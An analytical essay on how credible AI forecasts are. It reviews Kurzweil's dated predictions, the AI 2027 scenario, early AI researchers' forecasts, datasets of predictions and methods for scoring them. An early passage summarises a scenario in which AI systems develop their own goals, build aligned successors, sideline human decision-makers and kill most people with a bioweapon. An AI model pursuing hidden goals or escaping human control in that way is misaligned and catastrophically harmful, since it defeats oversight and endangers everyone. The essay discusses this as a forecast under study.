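# How credible are popular predictions of near-term machine intelligence and of AI-run government?

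## What is being predicted and how a prediction is checked

For more than seventy years, computer scientists, inventors, philosophers and journalists have published predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some predict when a machine will think as well as a person, and others describe what will happen to people once it does. The best-known predictions reached the public through popular books and essays. Their claims fall into three groups: machine intelligence, human augmentation and government by algorithm.

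In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil makes typical predictions about machines and bodies. He predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that nobody can tell it from a human. He also predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have extended their minds many millions of times over. He calls that extension the Singularity, a word he borrows from physics because people today cannot foresee what lies beyond it.

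Government by algorithm means that software makes, or largely determines, public decisions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes one way this could happen. In the ending they think likelier, governments and companies hand work to AI systems because the systems are so capable. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that by 2030 humans may still formally approve decisions but have little real power. He and his colleagues mean this as a warning. Three of them later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with their best-known critics, and both sides agreed that current AIs should not have autonomous control of government decisions. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz opposed giving the future over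 to AI but expected very strong pressure to do so.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

### Optimists, pessimists and sceptics

Kurzweil, the leading optimist, expects the coming decades to bring material abundance and an end to ageing. He thinks people will merge with AI and so won't have to compete with it. Kokotajlo's team is pessimistic. In the ending they consider more likely, AI systems develop their own goals, build successors that share those goals, and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030.

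The two camps predict similar dates. Kurzweil told Science Friday, a radio programme, that he was keeping his date of 2029 for a machine passing the Turing test, though he thought it would probably happen sooner. In the Asterisk essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, for a demanding version of AGI, meaning that each saw a 50% chance of it by that year. Accepting Kurzweil's date is therefore no reason to accept his optimistic ending. The outcome depends on whether people can shape the goals of systems more capable than themselves, which neither camp treats as settled. Kurzweil concedes that human survival is in question if people fail to manage the dangers. Kokotajlo's team wrote a second ending in which the leading company slows down for a few months and humanity survives, although Lifland told AXRP that they tried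 and failed to write a realistic happy ending that did not depend on luck.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard quotes their complaint that utopians and dystopians alike treat it as "akin to a separate species". They expect large effects, but at the pace of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. They think people will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years.

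The main disagreement is over AI that does AI research. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, expects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such systems will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. People call the resulting rapid rise in ability an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Asterisk essay that nobody will reach full AGI inside a laboratory, because developers will need feedback from the real world, and that need will limit the pace of progress. They say their "normal technology" view will have failed or lost its use if companies develop and deploy full AGI within the decade.

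The two camps' near-term predictions are hard to tell apart. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about this period and found none. All of them thought full AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

### Four forms of prediction

A dated forecast puts a year on an event, and it fails when the year ends without the event. Kurzweil's 2029 is one.

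A conditional claim has the form "if people build X, Y will follow". Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cite the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 argument that a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run will cause mass unemployment. Events can refute this claim only if someone builds such an AI and mass unemployment does not follow. Until then, critics have to challenge the reasoning. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is also conditional, so a year without catastrophe is weak evidence for either side.

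An illustrative scenario describes one possible future in detail, and most of the details will be wrong. Lifland told AXRP that his team wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. For instance, they had to give their fictional AI a particular goal, and he recalls putting the chance of the one they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%. They also could not just write down the most likely event for each month, because that would leave out anything extraordinary. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, to use Lifland's figure, the chance of at least one such event in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or 84%.

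A reader should therefore judge a scenario by its general course, meaning the speed of progress and the order of the main events. But almost any scenario can be defended if its details do not count, so the numerical forecasts that Kokotajlo's team published beside theirs are a better thing to grade. The whole team saw 2027, the year in the title, as one of the most likely single years. The three main authors' medians at publication were later (2028, 2031 and 2031) because each also gave some weight to much later dates.

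A company target states what people who control part of the outcome intend to achieve. In September 2026, OpenAI executives said that the company had come 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year, as TMTPost reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026). The company can postpone such a target, drop it quietly, or meet it by choosing its own definition of AGI, and outsiders cannot easily inspect an internal system.

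Predictions may concern different stages of the same development. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, products use it widely, and productivity, jobs or security measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software may take less time, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

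### Hits, probabilities and the Brier score

Grading a prediction starts with a resolution criterion, the stated test that decides whether it came true. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast relies on the Turing test, but Alan Turing never specified how to run it, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had to write their own, stricter rules for a bet on the forecast. If a writer forecasts an AI "Omega point" for 2040, a grader must first find out what would count as one. Armstrong and Sotala recommend reducing such claims to the part that observation could refute, without making them stronger or weaker to suit the grader's taste.

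Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need precise tests that somebody can verify, and these are narrower than what most people mean by AGI. Because narrow targets are easier to hit, Sarma and colleagues think the platforms' dates are probably too early compared with those from expert surveys.

The simplest way to grade a set of forecasts is by the share that were hits. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The share is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. That choice matters a great deal in small batches. The ten forecasts from 2025 produced two hits and five partial hits, which is 20% without partial credit and 45% with it.

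A hit rate also ignores difficulty. Someone who predicts every year that nothing unusual will happen will usually be right, but the predictions won't be informative. Timing also complicates grading. In 2018 the report's writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They defend the harsh grade by arguing, reasonably, that a forecast should count as wrong if it hasn't come true by its deadline.

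Probabilities carry more information. A forecaster has good calibration if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives as

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_t$ is the probability given to event $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gave an event 10%, another gave it 60%, and it happened. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event had not happened, their scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have scored better by doing that.

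Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain (lower is better). If graders used the plain distance instead, she could expect 0.42 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do better by exaggerating. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) derives this flaw in general form. It also reports that on ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting ability, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) scored 0.086, and the best AI systems at the time scored 0.103.

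These methods don't work well on a single event. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single Brier score of 0.81 may be bad luck. AGI will arrive once, if at all, and Sarma and colleagues note that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about something without precedent. A forecast that gives only a year, with no probability, can't be given a Brier score.

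### How a record gets distorted

Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to checking a prediction. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie examined Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, it was false. If it meant only that computing would move into small portable devices, it was already true by 2005, since people could buy a BlackBerry in 2002. Careful writers also make vague predictions. The Asterisk essay calls it "possible" that AI will beat human experts on a long list of benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, which no outcome could refute, but it also makes the firmer claim that most existing benchmarks will fall within a few years.

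Another problem is that some forecasters grade their own predictions. Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 and found almost none of them wrong. The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, but it keeps the original wording and publishes a reason for each verdict, so that outsiders can object.

A verdict based only on famous predictions, such as those in best-selling books, can be skewed because people remember the lucky hits and ridiculous misses and forget the rest. Armstrong and Sotala avoided this problem by using a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had gathered through a systematic literature search. In 95 of them, the predictor gave a date for human-level AI. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from forecasts that had already failed.

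### The moving definition of AGI

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) finds four incompatible definitions of "artificial general intelligence" in use today. In its account, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same phrase as a book title because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover everything from chess programs to spam filters.

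Sarma and colleagues list more definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but does not specify which tasks count or how many make "most". Dan Hendrycks and co-authors score AI on ten human mental abilities, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. The Asterisk essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

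As a result, one system can count as AGI under one definition but not under another, which is the central problem in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early model in 2023, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disagreed about what to call it. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that after machines won at chess and Go, people in the field redefined intelligence to keep humans distinct from machines, whereas AI companies have lately tried to remove the distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that AGI came with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field, said that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

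After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, announced that "AGI has arrived", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era", which Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads as a claim about history with no measurement behind it. When a reporter asked whether this was an official declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. OpenAI had replaced the agreement's AGI trigger with a fixed term, which removed one of the few situations in which someone had to decide, with money at stake, whether AGI existed.

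Huxiu treats the continuing dispute over AGI as proof that it has not arrived. This inference is weak, because people can agree about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. The fair way to judge a prediction is by the definition its author gave when making it.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can work for days on tasks that span several occupations and write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments. Its reliability lags behind its abilities, since it can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Its score on the same problems can also vary by 37 percentage points depending on the software that connects it to them. An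 AI that ran a shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. The effects on work are visible but uneven. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than expected, while a European Central Bank survey found that firms that use AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. Mowshowitz finds the newer GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful. The same week, American security agencies and companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption, after advances in code-breaking that came partly from AI.

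## Early researchers' forecasts of machine intelligence, 1957 to 1993

Several founders of AI research expected machines to match people by about 1980. The best-known of their forecasts comes from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a banquet speech that Herbert Simon wrote with Allen Newell and delivered in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He cited a program that proved theorems, another that played a fair game of checkers and a computer that composed music, but warned that such successes were still very few.

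He then made four predictions for the next ten years, all of which appear in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

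The chess prediction came true in 1997, forty years after the speech, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Gobet, in *Herbert A. Simon (1916-2001)*, recalls that Simon felt vindicated and thought the error in timing rather small. But he was disappointed that Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, because he had expected rules of thumb to pick out the promising moves. The theorem prediction came true in 1996, when a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The psychology prediction failed outright, and Gobet describes Simon's disappointment, late in life, as other approaches overtook his own kind of psychology.

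In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, traced it to a 1960 essay. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough terrain, face-to-face service or some kinds of problem-solving. He argued from comparative advantage that even if machines are better at everything, it makes economic sense to give people the work at which they are least inferior.

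Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. I don't think the passage softens the technical claim much, 

because comparative advantage would leave people with work even if machines could do all of it. The technical forecast was as bold as it sounds, and it was wrong. The economic forecast did better: Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, found that the essay's predictions about the division of labour between people and machines held up remarkably well.

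### Minsky and Good

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but the forecast can't be refuted because he said "may". In 1967 he wrote more firmly that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s, although he gave no test for "substantially solved".

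The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his, and is too doubtful to count against him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and that another researcher accused the reporter of inventing quotations. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as nearly ready to explore the Moon alone, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

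The British mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast for machine intelligence several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he put the date at 1994, give or take ten years.

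I. J. Good's reasoning has held up better than his predicted dates. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument is about what would follow if such a machine were built, so his missed dates do not refute it. He also expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

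### Moravec and Vinge extrapolate from hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the growth of computer power. He estimated the human brain's computing power and projected when computers would match it. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, most participants agreed with his estimate that this was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032.

The method depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. One minority at the workshop thought that the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of the brain, while another thought they might be ten orders short. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows tenfold in about five years, so parity would be at most 15 years away on the first estimate and as much as 50 on the second. A computer that matched the brain's power would still need the right software. Armstrong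 and Sotala object that forecasts of this type work only if AI needs no new insights, which forecasters often fail to show.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on the same hardware trend and reported the workshop's disagreement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A critic had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added firm dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

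Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005. His thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in every area, but his wider window, which ends in 2030, has four years left. He also wrote that if his forecast failed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever "wake up", but computing power kept growing.

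Vinge's forecast is hard to grade, even though it gives dates, because AI was only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought computer networks might also become superhumanly intelligent, biologists might improve the brain, or people might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman themselves. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence", so by a loose enough standard, the event he predicted had nearly happened already.

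### What the sceptics got right and wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and RealClearBooks accepts that this was true at the time. Muehlhauser, who had expected the report to be weak, judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely responded to it, and when they did, they often misstated its claims.

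Dreyfus's mistake was partly in his wording. He often said that a "digital computer" could not do something, but other passages make clear that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Read literally, those statements ruled out far more than his evidence did. The chess player David Levy was more plainly wrong in 1973, when he said that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* recounts how a hard-fought win over a computer later that decade unnerved Levy.

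In 1973, the British mathematician James Lighthill published a critical review of AI research. He argued that the field had not delivered what its founders promised, and that methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Later histories support him on this. According to one that Muehlhauser quotes, the early techniques worked only on carefully simplified problems in restricted areas.

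The British government used Lighthill's report to justify ending support for AI research in all but two universities. The cuts proved too broad. By 1986 Britain had restored the funding, and one American computer company was saving an estimated $40 million a year with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a narrow task.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, arguably made the best forecasts. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single one had a simple function, which fairly describes a neural network. He gave no date for it, and two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. But even he expected more in the next ten or twenty years from programs based on rules of thumb than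 from simulated neurons.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Armstrong and Sotala's wider sample came from the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, and goes back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 dated predictions to a single year for human-level AI. He used the year the author gave a 50% chance, or the midpoint if the author gave a range. If someone dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjustment.

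The most common predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. A popular explanation is that this range is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. The cluster is modest, and Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence. They found no support for the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

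Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to expect poor forecasts. People become expert judges when they quickly learn whether their guesses were right, and forecasters of human-level AI get almost no such feedback. It is also much easier to predict when steady work will finish than when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for so long that they thought a solution was probably not close.

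Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts did no better than others rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was made, including whether it was based on "expert authority". Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

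Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's occupation, and the groups looked different:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Despite these differences, the corrected data do not show whether experts forecast better than outsiders. People who expect AI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that this makes experts' dates too early, perhaps by decades.

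A second criticism concerns the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala saw that these looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that short forecasts fail first. If in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30, six of the nine predictions would have failed by the end of 2010. Three of those six would be ten-year forecasts, which made up only a third of the total. Failed predictions should therefore look shorter than the rest. If they don't, newer predictions must differ from older ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. However, predictions from before and after 2000 have similar distributions when compared directly, which gives their conclusion some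 support.

The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the 65 forecasts in a cleaned version to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews.

### Does past failure count against present forecasts?

People who dismiss current predictions because earlier ones were wrong are generalizing from a few famous optimists to the whole field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The excitement of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, and Muehlhauser knew of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

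The early failures justify distrust of unaided expert intuition. Simon and Minsky knew the technology as well as anyone, but they underestimated how hard it would be to get from programs that solved simple problems to programs that solved hard ones. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded from case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. A present-day researcher who offers a date on instinct deserves little more trust than Simon did. If the researcher offers a model, critics can check it, although Moravec's case shows how much can depend on a single uncertain number.

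Those failures do not show that human-level AI is far off. The earlier predicted dates will have been wrong whether it arrives in 2035 or 2135. The implications of a long wait depend on what one believed at the start. Someone who was sure in 1960 that AI would come within a century, but had no idea when, would have given each decade a 10% chance. After six decades without it, they should give each of the remaining four a 25% chance. Someone who doubted that AI was possible at all should have become more doubtful as the decades passed, unless progress gave them reason to think otherwise.

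By 1973, after years of disappointing results in computer chess, Levy felt safe in calling an electronic champion science fiction. Deep Blue won 24 years later. Distrust of experts is a reason to spread one's own forecast over a wider range of dates, both earlier and later.

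## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions about computers

Kurzweil has not changed his two main dates since 2005: 2029 for a machine that can pass as human in conversation, and 2045 for the Singularity. He bases both on a model he calls the law of accelerating returns, so critics can check his reasoning as well as his dates.

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that computers improve faster as they get better, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every year. As computers become more useful, people also spend more on developing them, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. Every method of building computers eventually reaches its limits, but he argues that a new method has always taken over. Moore's law, the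 observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth such method since the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, turns this into equations. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, $V$ the computing power that a dollar buys, and $N$ the resources that go into computing:

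$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V, \qquad N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}$$

If $N$ stayed constant, knowledge would grow exponentially. Because $N$ itself grows exponentially, knowledge grows double exponentially.

The equations assume much of what they are meant to prove. If each discovery made the next one harder, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to $W^a$, with $a$ below 1, instead of $W$. Growing resources would then produce only ordinary exponential growth, and constant resources would produce something slower. Kurzweil doesn't consider this case. He does consider values of $a$ above 1, which would make knowledge infinite in finite time, but rejects them because matter and energy are finite.

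The law therefore depends on the historical data. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his account, this speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

### One extrapolation, worked through

The 2005 appendix fits a curve to these machines. If $S$ is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

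$$S = 10^{\,6.00 \times (20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} \,-\, 11.00}$$

For 2023, the middle term is 3.4 to the power 1.23, or about 4.5. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 16.03, so $1,000 should buy roughly 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil puts the human brain's capacity at about the same number. His 2001 estimate multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶. He concluded that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in about 2023.

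Kurzweil's curve was too steep. It implied that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His 2024 book gives the actual gain as about 11,200-fold, a twentieth of that. The doubling time should have shrunk from about fourteen months to eleven, but it averaged sixteen. Computing did keep getting exponentially cheaper, which is a substantial success for a forecast of this length. But growth did not accelerate, and it was slower than the yearly doubling he had reported in 2001. Diminishing returns combined with rising spending would produce this pattern. Kurzweil still writes that "we have kept on schedule", although a twentyfold shortfall is a delay of nearly six years at sixteen months per doubling.

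Six years is not much, and when computing power grows exponentially, even a large change in the amount required generally moves the predicted date only a little. According to the appendix, simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more than simulating only what each brain region does. On Kurzweil's curve, that moves the date only from 2023 to about 2031.

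Kurzweil's argument depends most on the step from hardware to intelligence. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power by 2010, but he did not claim that they would think like people that year. He allowed more time for software, and the hardware curve does not show how long software takes to develop. He accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called the question of software "more controversial".

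His main answer was that scientists would copy the brain's design. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and that by 2030 microscopic robots would be able to scan a brain from inside its blood vessels. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that this shows at most that software would improve quickly in some sense. Kurzweil never measured software's progress in years or compared it with hardware's, so his argument doesn't show that software would be ready by 2029.

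The date of 2045 has an even weaker basis. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's new computers then provide 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as much as ten billion human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys that much, so a year's production is a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. Kurzweil places the Singularity in the mid-2040s because he thinks the computing power of the early 2030s would not change human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts sees no reason to set the threshold at a billion times the power of all human brains.

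Kurzweil's own numbers don't quite lead to 2045 either. In the appendix, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2049, but at sixteen months per doubling that would happen in the 2070s. The increase in intelligence he predicts has also varied, though nobody has a scale for measuring it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him as expecting people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In his 2024 book, the figure is in the millions. Itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* also puts it in the millions, and reported in September 2026 that he was standing by his old dates.

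### How well he predicted 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions are easier to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, and both he and his readers have graded its predictions.

The blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied in January 2010 that he had made 108. IEEE Spectrum reported that he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Later that year he published a full review, which split the predictions into 147 and counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct.

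Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of 257 AI predictions, wanted graders with no stake in the result. For his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website called Youtopia, graded them more harshly on the same scale. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

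| Graders | Year predicted | Number of statements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% entirely or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, full review of 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% entirely or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
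| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | More than half strongly wrong |

Whether a prediction came true can depend on the meaning of a single word. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people who spoke different languages would commonly use translation software to talk by phone. He defended this by pointing to smartphone apps that had appeared at the end of 2009, and conceded only that one could quibble about how common their use was. He was right if "commonly used" means that people can buy the product, but wrong if it means that people ordinarily use it. One commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a thing common once it is on sale, regardless of its price or how few people own it. The ordinary meaning is the fairer standard, because readers in 1999 had no way of knowing that he meant something else.

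The count also depends on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on a passage whose only bold claim failed. Many of the predictions also tend to be right or wrong together, since several are different ways of predicting that computers would get faster. A percentage based on these 172 statements is therefore much weaker evidence than one based on 172 independent predictions.

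Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The criticism of his self-assessment is well supported, because neither group of volunteers rated his predictions nearly as accurate as he did. His skill as a forecaster is harder to judge. Armstrong said that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody knows what score chance would produce on predictions like these, or how another well-informed technologist would have done in 1999.

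Some of Kurzweil's correct predictions were also less original than they seem. In 1990, when about two million people had internet access, he predicted portable computers connected to international information networks. IEEE Spectrum points out that the French government had been giving out terminals since 1981, and that the French already used them to buy train tickets and exchange messages. Kurzweil was still right about how far the idea would spread, which an American newspaper had doubted three years earlier.

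Another commenter, reviewing the 2019 predictions in 2020, found that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. There was no sign of computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, while speech recognition and translation apps had arrived, though only in the previous few years. This pattern fits poorly with the law of accelerating returns, which is supposed to make hardware the predictable part.

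### What he predicted for 2029

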